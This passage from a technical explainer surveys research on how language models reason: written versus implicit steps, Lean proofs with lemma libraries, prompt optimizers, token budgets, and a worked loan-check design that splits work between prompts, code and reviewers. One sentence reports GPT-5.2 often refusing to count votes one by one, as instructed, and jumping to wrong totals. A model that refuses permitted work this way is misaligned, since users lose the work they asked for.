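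The problems with levels needed far more layers than this. Vompa and Tammet increased the number from 8 to 128 before direct answers caught up with written steps, and they cannot fully explain why so many were needed. Written steps also remained better on problems deeper than six levels, the greatest depth in the training data. These transformers had advantages that ordinary language models lack. They could read the problem in both directions, and they received labels marking each token as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

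Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained the pretrained model Qwen3-0.6B to choose the next step of a proof without writing anything first. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to tell the right step from the wrong ones. When training moved gradually from easy problems to harder ones, the model reached 98% accuracy on problems with a lookahead of up to 256. When training included the full range of problems from the start, accuracy stayed at about 45%.

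A fixed number of layers could handle a lookahead of 256 here because each rule had only one condition, and the hardest problems contained just two chains, one of which led to the goal. Merging neighbouring rules in pairs would take eight rounds, though the experiment doesn't establish that the model used this shortcut. Progress slowed as training went on, and Huang and colleagues estimate a maximum lookahead of about 324 for this model and 82 for Pythia-1.4B, an older one. Training with the gradual increase also improved results on some existing benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.9% on ProofWriter, a set of questions about facts and rules in plain English, compared with 40.6% after equally long training without the gradual increase. On PrOntoQA, a similar benchmark, the scores were 57.1% and 52.0%, and on LogiQA there was no significant difference.

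### Long derivations with written steps

Writing out steps doesn't make long derivations reliable. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on Prolog problems with depths of up to 22 and let them think before answering. All eight were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but beyond a depth of 10 most approached 50%, the level of guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, but was right only 67% of the time at a depth of 20. A Prolog interpreter takes half a second to run even the largest program.

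A proof takes more work than its depth suggests, because most rules have several conditions that each need their own derivation, and the proof has to use every rule and fact in the program. At a depth of 22 the program is 62,000 tokens long, and most of the models could write no more than 64,000 tokens, so a complete derivation may not have fitted. This limit can't fully explain the failures, because most models' reasoning stopped getting longer as the problems got deeper. Several models began to call nearly every statement unprovable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements at the greatest depth.

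To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about programs of the same length (roughly 2,600 tokens). Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth zero to 68.3% at depth 10. A question at depth zero only requires finding a fact that the program states outright, and the same models got 99.1% of these right when the programs were 133 tokens long. A long list of facts in a prompt therefore lowers accuracy even if the model only has to look something up.

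These programs contain exactly one rule for each kind of conclusion, so a model never has to choose between ways of proving something. Logic grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, do involve such choices. *ZebraLogic* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, and that larger models and more computation at run time did not remove the decline. The models it tested, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are no longer a good guide to where current models fail.

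### Definitions, lemmas and outlines

Mathematicians rarely prove a theorem from first principles. They use definitions and lemmas (smaller results proved earlier), which can be stored and reused like any other precomputation. Researchers can measure how much these help a model by having it write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the proofs can be scored automatically.

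In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) built a Lean library from 30 papers in a young area of theory on how a program can produce new valid strings after seeing examples of an unknown language. They then gave GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, five unpublished theorems. Every run included the formal statement of the theorem, Lean's general mathematics library and five related papers. Some runs added only basic definitions, others added 161 files of definitions and lemmas, and others added only the files relevant according to a reference proof. Half of the runs also included a proof in ordinary mathematical language.

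| Material supplied | Without a written proof | With a written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Basic definitions | 23 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| All 161 files | 40 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Relevant files only | 40 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

The library raised the success rate from 48% to 79%, while the written proof made almost no difference. This is surprising because a complete proof is the most detailed outline a prompt could contain. The agent could probably find the argument itself or in the papers, but had more trouble expressing it in Lean. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) observed the same difficulty in *MathAdv* on undergraduate and graduate problems, where models often found a promising approach but failed to turn it into a valid Lean proof. Hints in ordinary language helped general-purpose models on those problems but could make specialized theorem provers worse.

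Li and Zhang's agent looked through the library's files as it worked, so its results are only indirect evidence about text in a prompt. A second experiment tested this more directly. Qwen3.6-27B answered 404 questions about papers in the same area, using excerpts from the papers. Adding relevant Lean definitions and theorem statements raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 78.6%, while adding unrelated Lean material raised it only to 71.1%. However, the questions tested reading and did not ask for proofs.

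Selecting the right lemmas matters more as a library grows. *TheoremBench* (2026) argues that accumulating lemmas in long prompts scales poorly, and instead adds a few selected results to the theorem as explicit assumptions. A precise statement of the goal can also help. In *LeanCat* (2025), a category theory benchmark, adding the formal statement to an ordinary-language description improved nearly all models' results on medium-difficulty problems. Two models also solved 2.5% of the hard problems, where no model had solved any without the formal statement.

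Putting inference rules in the prompt helps a model less if it already knows them. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested models on derivations in OWL, a formal language for describing categories, such as diseases, and how they are related. Adding the rules to the prompt roughly doubled or tripled Qwen3-32B's scores, including the share of answers in the correct format. The rules did little for GPT-o4-mini and lowered its scores on a large medical vocabulary. The paper suggests that GPT-o4-mini had already learned the rules, so adding them only made the prompt longer.

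Strategies are less specific than lemmas. In *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (Shi, Huang et al., 2026), a strong model described the type of a mathematical problem, a suitable approach and the general steps, without any calculations or the answer. For one equation with fractions, a smaller model failed in all eight attempts on its own and succeeded in two of four with the description, though it still had to write out the solution. This is only one example, and the main reported gains come from training the smaller model until it no longer needs the description.

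The advice to multiply both sides by the lowest common denominator would work for many equations, so a developer could put it in a system prompt. A proof outline is useful only for its own theorem, so Aristotle, a theorem-proving system, writes its outlines at run time. According to *Aristotle* (2025), the system first writes an informal proof and divides it into lemmas, each with a short proof. It then translates the lemmas into Lean, corrects them using Lean's error messages, and tries to prove them before the theorem itself. The lemmas often contain gaps or errors, but enough are useful that the system does better than it would with formal search alone.

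### The effort behind one new proof

The hardest of Li and Zhang's five theorems still took substantial work to prove after all this preparation. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes. With only the basic definitions, the agent failed in all 20 attempts. With the full library, it succeeded in five of ten attempts at high reasoning effort and in none of ten at medium effort. The high-effort runs took up to three hours in total per valid proof, even though about 87% of what the successful proofs relied on came from the library.

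When the agent received only the relevant files, nine of ten high-effort runs succeeded, which lowers the maximum to 100 minutes per proof. At medium effort, it still failed every time. Li and Zhang could select those files only because they already had a proof of the theorem. For a theorem nobody has proved, the search would include finding the relevant lemmas.

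## Dividing a task between the prompt and run-time computation

Li and Zhang's Lean library contained most of what the agent needed for its proofs, but the agent still had to construct each proof after it received the theorem. In many practical tasks, the developer can likewise prepare rules, plans or programs in advance, but some work remains for each case. Written reasoning is the usual choice for that work, though not always the best one.

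### Prompts that guide the steps

A better prompt can raise a model's score on reasoning tasks without replacing any of the reasoning. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, a method in which one model writes instructions for another. In each round, the first model receives the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores, and writes eight new ones. The table shows how PaLM 2-L, a Google model, scored on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, when its answer began with different phrases. OPRO found the last two phrases.

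| Start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 34.0% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

None of these phrases contains any mathematics, so the model still has to work out every step. This version of PaLM 2-L was not trained to follow instructions and only continued the text, so the phrases presumably worked by making a written solution a more likely continuation than a bare number. Another model, text-bison, was trained to follow instructions, and it scored 56.8% without an instruction and only 68.5% with the best one. Current models usually write out steps anyway, so they probably have even less to gain from such phrases.

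Small changes in wording had large effects. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, 22 points below the shorter version. On a task about when a person could have visited a place, OPRO's first description of a procedure lowered training accuracy from 64% to 42%, while a later description of much the same procedure raised it to 72%. A developer who tries only one wording of a rule can easily conclude that the rule is bad when the problem is the wording.

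In *Self-Discover*, Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) had models prepare one plan for each type of task. The model gets 39 general strategies, such as breaking a problem into parts, and a few unlabelled examples. It then uses three calls to select the useful strategies, adapt them to the task and arrange them as a form with named fields. The developer can reuse this form for every new case, but the model must fill in the fields each time, one after another.

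With these forms, GPT-4 averaged 81% on 23 difficult tasks, compared with 75% for an ordinary chain of thought and 58% for direct answers. The results differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Direct | Chain of thought | Self-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentences about sports | 54% | 61% | 90% |
| Recognizing sarcasm | 73% | 89% | 97% |
| Sorting words | 65% | 90% | 85% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 24% | 80% | 68% |
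| Multi-step arithmetic | 10% | 92% | 70% |

The form helped when the model had to identify everything relevant to a question, but it hurt performance when the model only had to carry out many simple steps, perhaps because the fields disrupted the natural order of the calculation.

An analysis of 200 competition problems supports this. PaLM 2-L wrote a new plan for each problem, and experts judged that a person could solve 175 of the problems by following the plans. The model answered 99 problems wrongly, 25 because of a bad plan and 74 because it made a mistake in carrying out a good one. Even with a good plan, it was right only 58% of the time. One problem asked for the number of primes in a row of Pascal's triangle. The model correctly wrote out the row, 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1, but then counted both sixes as primes, a mistake that a better plan would not have prevented. Zhou and colleagues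 suggest using tools or code for the calculations, which is consistent with Sprague and colleagues' results with a Python interpreter.

### Prompts that improve or shorten the steps

More recent optimizers also use the model's mistakes. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a prompt on a few training cases and shows another model the reasoning, the scores and any error messages. That model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation case, even if its average score is low, because it may contain a lesson that the others lack.

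On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, GEPA raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 Mini from 49.3% to 59.3%, or three more problems, and that of Qwen3 8B from 27.3% to 32.0%. Training Qwen's weights with reinforcement learning instead raised its accuracy to 38.0%, although GEPA did better on the other five benchmarks. The gains were far larger on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents. Qwen went from 42.3% to 62.3% there. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini included instructions on which documents the first search tends to miss and how to search for them. A prompt can supply that kind of knowledge as a rule, but rules help less on competition problems because each one mostly requires a new solution.

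Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, repeated the experiment with two newer reasoning models. On 250 held-out competition problems, GEPA raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and that of Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek's new prompt contained instructions to output only the final answer, prefer exact values to decimals and write multiple-choice answers in a certain format. Its average response became a third shorter, falling from 1,104 tokens to 727, partly because the model no longer explained the solution after finishing its reasoning. Much of DeepSeek's accuracy gain also seems to come from the answer format. The cause of Qwen's gain is less clear.

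Qwen's responses also became shorter, but the new prompt added so much text that the total rose by 63%, from 1,382 tokens per problem to 2,253. The prompt added about 1,250 input tokens and removed about 380 output tokens, so it saves money only if an output token costs more than 3.3 times as much as an input token.

A good validation score can be luck if an optimizer tries many prompts on few cases. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the gain to expect when none of the k candidates is really better than the original prompt as

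(σ ÷ √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of validation cases and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score on a single case. With σ = 0.24, n = 50 and k = 20, chance alone would produce an apparent gain of about 8.3 points. SkillOpt, another optimizer, gained 6 points under these conditions and only 0.4 on new problems. GEPA compared three candidates on 100 cases, for which the formula gives 3.4 points. It gained 6 points, and most of this carried over. The formula treats the candidates as independent, so it is only a rough guide, but it is a good argument for keeping a separate test set.

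Prompts can also shorten the reasoning. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) noticed that models derive the same facts again and again, such as the formula for a geometric series. They had a model solve problems, review its solutions and write down reusable "behaviours", each with a name and a one-line instruction. A thousand training problems yielded 785 behaviours. For a new problem, the model received the behaviours on the same topic.

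In one problem, a model must find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. Each die has a 1/6 chance of showing 5. The prompt includes a reminder to subtract the overlap, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/36 = 11/36, but the model still has to recognize the two events and do the sum. With such reminders, two reasoning models wrote up to 46% fewer tokens at similar or better accuracy. Reminders don't always shorten the reasoning, though. When a model was given reminders drawn from its own earlier attempts at the same problem, it was up to 10% more accurate than when it simply revised its first solution, but it wrote more.

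The handbook can grow large, and only a small part of it is useful for any one problem. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) and *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) therefore also retrieve a few relevant entries from a larger store. Didolkar and colleagues point out that their own version chooses entries based on the question alone, so the model can't look up another behaviour if one turns out to be necessary halfway through.

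In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model keeps notes while it works through a series of problems and revises them without seeing the correct answers. The most useful note it wrote was a program. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, such as 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) for 7, 7, 8 and 11. A program has at most 7,680 expressions to try (24 orders of the numbers × 64 choices of operators × 5 ways to place the brackets), which takes a computer almost no time.

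GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles with a plain prompt. When it could keep notes, it wrote a Python program early in the series that tries the combinations, saved it and reused it on later puzzles, which raised its accuracy to 99%. With the same instructions and permission to run code, but no notes, it reached only 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept calculating by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. GPT-4o-mini also benefited little from notes across the tasks, because it found too few correct solutions to save. The stored program moved the steps to the Python interpreter rather than enabling GPT-4o to solve the puzzles without running code.

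### How many tokens to allow

If the model does have to write out steps, the developer needs to know how many. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies how this number grows with the size of the input. It uses a simplified picture of a transformer called BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), which limits how much information can travel through the model in one pass and ignores the number of layers. If we cut the text at any point, information from the earlier part can reach the later part in only two ways. The model can pass on a summary of a few bits, made before it processes the later part, and it can look up a few individual tokens from the earlier part. Both limits stay the same however long the text is.

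Suppose the text lists 20 votes, and the question is whether more than half are yes. We cut the list after the tenth vote and allow a two-bit summary of the first ten. Those votes can contain 0 to 10 yes votes, so there are eleven possible counts, but two bits can distinguish only four. At least two counts, say 4 and 6, must therefore share a summary. If the last ten votes contain 5 yes votes, the totals are 9 and 11, which require different answers. The model has the same summary in both cases and gives the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Looking up individual votes doesn't help if the two lists agree on every vote the model looks up.

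Each token the model writes lets it look up a few more votes. The full proof uses longer lists that agree on enough votes to cover these lookups too. It shows that the number of tokens the model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of votes. The same bound holds for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, and for checking whether a list contains two numbers whose sum with the last number is a multiple of some fixed number.

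Following a chain of references takes about one token per reference, regardless of how many entries the table has. A model that follows three cross-references in a contract therefore needs to write down about three results, whether the contract has 20 clauses or 2,000. By contrast, counting the late payments in a bank statement takes more tokens as the statement gets longer.

These bounds apply to real models only to the extent that the picture is accurate, which nobody has proved. Counting votes is in TC0, so a transformer whose precision grows with the input could in principle do it in one pass. Conversely, checking whether a list contains an odd number of ones is easy under BAPO because a one-bit summary is enough, but the models that Xu and colleagues tested did little better than chance on a similar question when they answered directly.

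Still, experiments with GPT-5.2 fit the predictions well. On inputs of 5 to 101 items, its accuracy without reasoning fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Tomlinson and colleagues then turned off the hidden reasoning and told the model to write exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the number and network problems, 50 or 100 words were too few for the larger inputs, but 200 were enough even for the largest. On the votes, GPT-5.2 often refused to count one by one or jumped straight to a wrong total. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on 101 votes, far more than it needed, even though no fixed length would be enough for every input.

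Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that longer chains keep adding power. If r(n) is a reasonable step budget for inputs of length n, and at least n, then for every ε > 0

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with at most a fixed multiple of r(n) steps, and ⊊ means the set on its right contains everything in the set on its left, and more. For example, transformers can solve some problem with n^1.1 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n steps. Even for an input of a million tokens, n^1.1 is only about four times n.

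The proof starts from a much coarser result, that r⁹ steps are more powerful than r steps. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem because transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other with a limited loss of speed. Suppose that r^1.1 steps were no better than r. We could take a problem that needs r^1.2 steps and add meaningless symbols to each input until the same number of steps counts as only r^1.1 for the new length. By assumption, r steps at the new length would then be enough. A transformer can write the extra symbols itself, so r^1.2 steps would be no better than r^1.1 on the original problem. After 80 such equalities, r⁹ steps would be no better than r, which contradicts the coarser result.

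The theorem shows that no single budget, such as ten reasoning tokens per input token, is enough for every solvable problem. It doesn't show which practical tasks need the extra steps. It also covers only budgets at least as long as the input, so it doesn't show whether 100 tokens of reasoning are enough for a 2,000-token application.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) defines a question's token complexity as the length of the shortest chain with which a given model still answers it correctly. If three questions need 10, 30 and 80 tokens, a budget of 80 for each allows 240 in total, while giving each question only what it needs would take 120. On a set of mathematics questions, asking models to be concise shortened their chains by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, while the estimated optimum was 3.2 to 11.2 times shorter than an ordinary chain. Reaching that optimum would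 require knowing in advance how many tokens each question needs. The minimum also depends on the model. In one comparison at similar accuracy, it averaged 42.4 tokens for Anthropic's Haiku and 17.9 for the stronger Sonnet.

A developer can set a token budget by running a few hundred of their own cases with a generous limit and comparing the lengths of the correct responses with the sizes of the inputs. If invoices with 50 items take up to 400 tokens and invoices with 100 items take up to 700, a reasonable limit is 100 tokens plus 6 per item, with some margin. A fixed limit of 1,000 tokens would work in a test with short invoices but start to cut off answers at about 150 items.

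### Other places for the computation

Written reasoning is only one way to do the work that the prompt can't. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Where the work happens | Cost | Main risk | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | input tokens and a short answer | a case the rules don't cover | every rule, before use |
| Written steps | output tokens for each case | errors that add up | each chain, after the model writes it |
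| Code or a solver | a short call and little computing time | a wrong program or wrong inputs | the program before use, the inputs for each case |
| Several short calls | output tokens, but less text to reread | a summary that leaves something out | the steps and each summary |
| Steps trained into the weights | a training run, then no extra tokens | cases unlike the training examples | mostly just the answers |
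| Hidden states | more computation for each piece of text | errors that are hard to trace | very little by default |

Code is the obvious choice when a fixed procedure determines the answer. It takes almost no compute to run, and its accuracy doesn't decline as the number of steps grows. For logical rules, a solver can do the same job. The Prolog interpreter took half a second to solve problems that most reasoning models failed to solve. The model still has to translate the case into the right inputs, and these are the most important thing to check, because even a correct program will return the wrong result if the model enters a yearly income as a monthly one.

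Several short calls make sense when the work needs judgement but would take too much text in a single call. In the version that Brösamle and Eckstein studied, the model ends each segment with a summary and starts the next segment from the summary alone. They proved that this lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine with about as many steps as before, while the length of the text depends only on how much memory the machine uses. They also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying numbers and going back after a contradiction. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept everything in one chain failed once the text became too long.

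Splitting a long chain of reasoning into segments can greatly reduce attention computation, even if the model writes the same number of tokens. When a model writes 10,000 tokens in one chain, each token attends to all earlier ones, which makes about 50 million pairs. Ten segments of 1,000 tokens, each starting from a 200-token summary, make only 7 million. But anything left out of a summary is permanently lost. Code can check parts of a summary, for example that no row of a Sudoku grid repeats a number.

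Training can teach a model to answer without written steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models on full solutions, then deleted the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time until only the answer remained. GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers directly with up to 99% accuracy. Much larger models without this training struggle to multiply five-digit numbers. This is strong evidence that the larger models are limited at multiplication by what they have learned, not by having too few layers.

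Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained models to give immediately the answers they had reached with slower methods. This worked when the slow method rephrased a question or removed a misleading opinion from it. It failed for chains of thought on GSM8K, where the steps differ from problem to problem. Removing all the steps at once may partly explain the failure, because Deng and colleagues removed them gradually and got a larger model above 50% on GSM8K. That is still far below what models achieve when they write out the steps.

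A less ambitious option is to train the model to write shorter chains. Didolkar and colleagues trained four models on solutions that another model had written with its behaviours in the prompt. Even without behaviours in their own prompts, the trained models were more accurate on AIME problems and wrote fewer tokens than models trained on ordinary solutions. The answers in the two training sets were about equally accurate (44.4% and 42.7%), so better answers can't explain much of the difference.

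Training suits a stable procedure that the model will use very often. A bank that changes its lending policy every few months would have to retrain and retest the model each time, but it could change a written rule in a minute. *TalentRL* (2026) similarly distinguishes stored procedures that people can read, kept outside the model as text or programs, from those merged into the weights or stored as lists of numbers.

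The last option is for the model to pass hidden states from one round of computation to the next without turning them into text. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a calculation as a graph in which each node is an operation. A chain of thought writes down one result at a time, so the number of steps is proportional to the size of the graph. Hidden states can hold many results at once, so the number of rounds depends only on the graph's depth. To add up 1,024 numbers in pairs, a chain of thought writes 1,023 sums, while a model that passes hidden states needs about ten rounds.

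In this comparison, the hidden-state model can grow with the size of the graph, so its advantage is in time and not necessarily in total computation. Written reasoning has the advantage that it can make random choices. Xu and Sato prove that this lets it estimate some quantities, such as the number of solutions to certain puzzles, that a deterministic model with hidden states can't estimate.

How much a person can learn from hidden states depends on the model's design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that starts with random tokens and revises a whole block of text over up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the current text and a list of numbers for each position. The model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on if nobody can interpret what it passes on, but only 1.1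 times if people can.

To find out which is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues replaced each list of numbers with one built from the eight most likely tokens at that position. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The most likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, so a person can largely follow the model's candidate text in each round. Finding out why a guess changed is harder, because every position can influence every other. They warn that the result depends on how this model works and may not hold for other designs, or after a lot of training that rewards only correct answers.

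Written steps are easier to inspect than computation within a forward pass, but they have to be read case by case, and a bank that handles 100,000 applications a year won't read the steps for each one. The steps may also be incomplete, because a model can do some of the work within a forward pass without writing it out. Rules in a prompt are more practical to review, because a lawyer can read all of them once, before the first customer applies. However, the lawyer still can't be sure that the model will apply them correctly.

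### A loan check

A hypothetical lender receives written applications for small loans. Each application is about 1,500 tokens long and includes a form, a letter and a summary of the applicant's bank statements. The lender requires, among other things, that the applicant has worked for the same employer for at least six months and that total loan repayments are no more than 35% of monthly net income. The token counts here are invented but realistic.

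The system prompt contains twelve eligibility rules in 900 tokens. As with the confidentiality agreements, each rule describes what to look for. For the employment rule, the model reports the start date, or "unclear" if the letter mentions a change of employer, a period of leave or self-employment. The model returns these findings with the loan amount, term, income and existing repayments, in about 80 tokens. It doesn't decide whether the applicant can afford the loan, because that would require several dependent calculations.

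Ordinary code does those. The monthly payment M on a loan of P over n months, at a monthly interest rate r, is

M = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

For a loan of €12,000 over 36 months at 0.5% a month, the monthly payment is €365.06 and the total interest is about €1,142. Suppose the applicant earns €1,900 a month and already repays €280. The two payments add up to €645.06, or 34.0% of income, so the loan is just within the limit. If a model had estimated the payment directly and been €20 too high, the lender would have rejected the applicant. The code also compares the dates and combines the results of all twelve rules.

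Some applications need a judgement that neither the rules nor the code can provide. One applicant started a new job two months ago, but according to the letter, the old employer merged with the new one and the work is the same. The code sends every "unclear" case to a second call, along with every case that fails a rule for which the lender allows exceptions. The second prompt contains only the rule in question and the lender's policy on exceptions. The model can write up to 600 tokens of reasoning and must quote the passage it relies on. An employee then reads the reasoning and decides.

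| Part of the check | Share of applications | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the application | 100% | 2,400 | 80 |
| Calculating and combining, by code | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning about exceptions | 10% | 2,000 | 600 |
| Average per application | | 2,600 | 140 |

If the model instead reasoned in writing about every application, it might use 2,400 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens on each. If output tokens are five times the price of input tokens, the divided design costs about 40% as much (3,300 units against 8,400, where a unit is the price of one input token). The employees also have 100 chains of reasoning to read per thousand applications instead of a thousand.

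The most dangerous mistake in this design is a wrong finding in the first call, because nobody reads most of those cases. If the model overlooks the change of employer and reports the start date of the old job, the application passes without any reasoning. The lender should have employees check a random sample of the ordinary cases, including the numbers the model passed to the code. It can also have the model quote the source of each number, so the code can at least confirm that the number appears in the application.

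The lender will also need to maintain the rules. *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that a stored procedure no longer includes the evidence that justified it, and recommends testing procedures, keeping old versions and being able to restore them. The lender can keep a few real cases with each rule and rerun them whenever it changes the prompt or the model. If employees keep approving the same exception, such as parental leave with a confirmed return date, the lender can add it to the employment rule so that those applications no longer need the second call.
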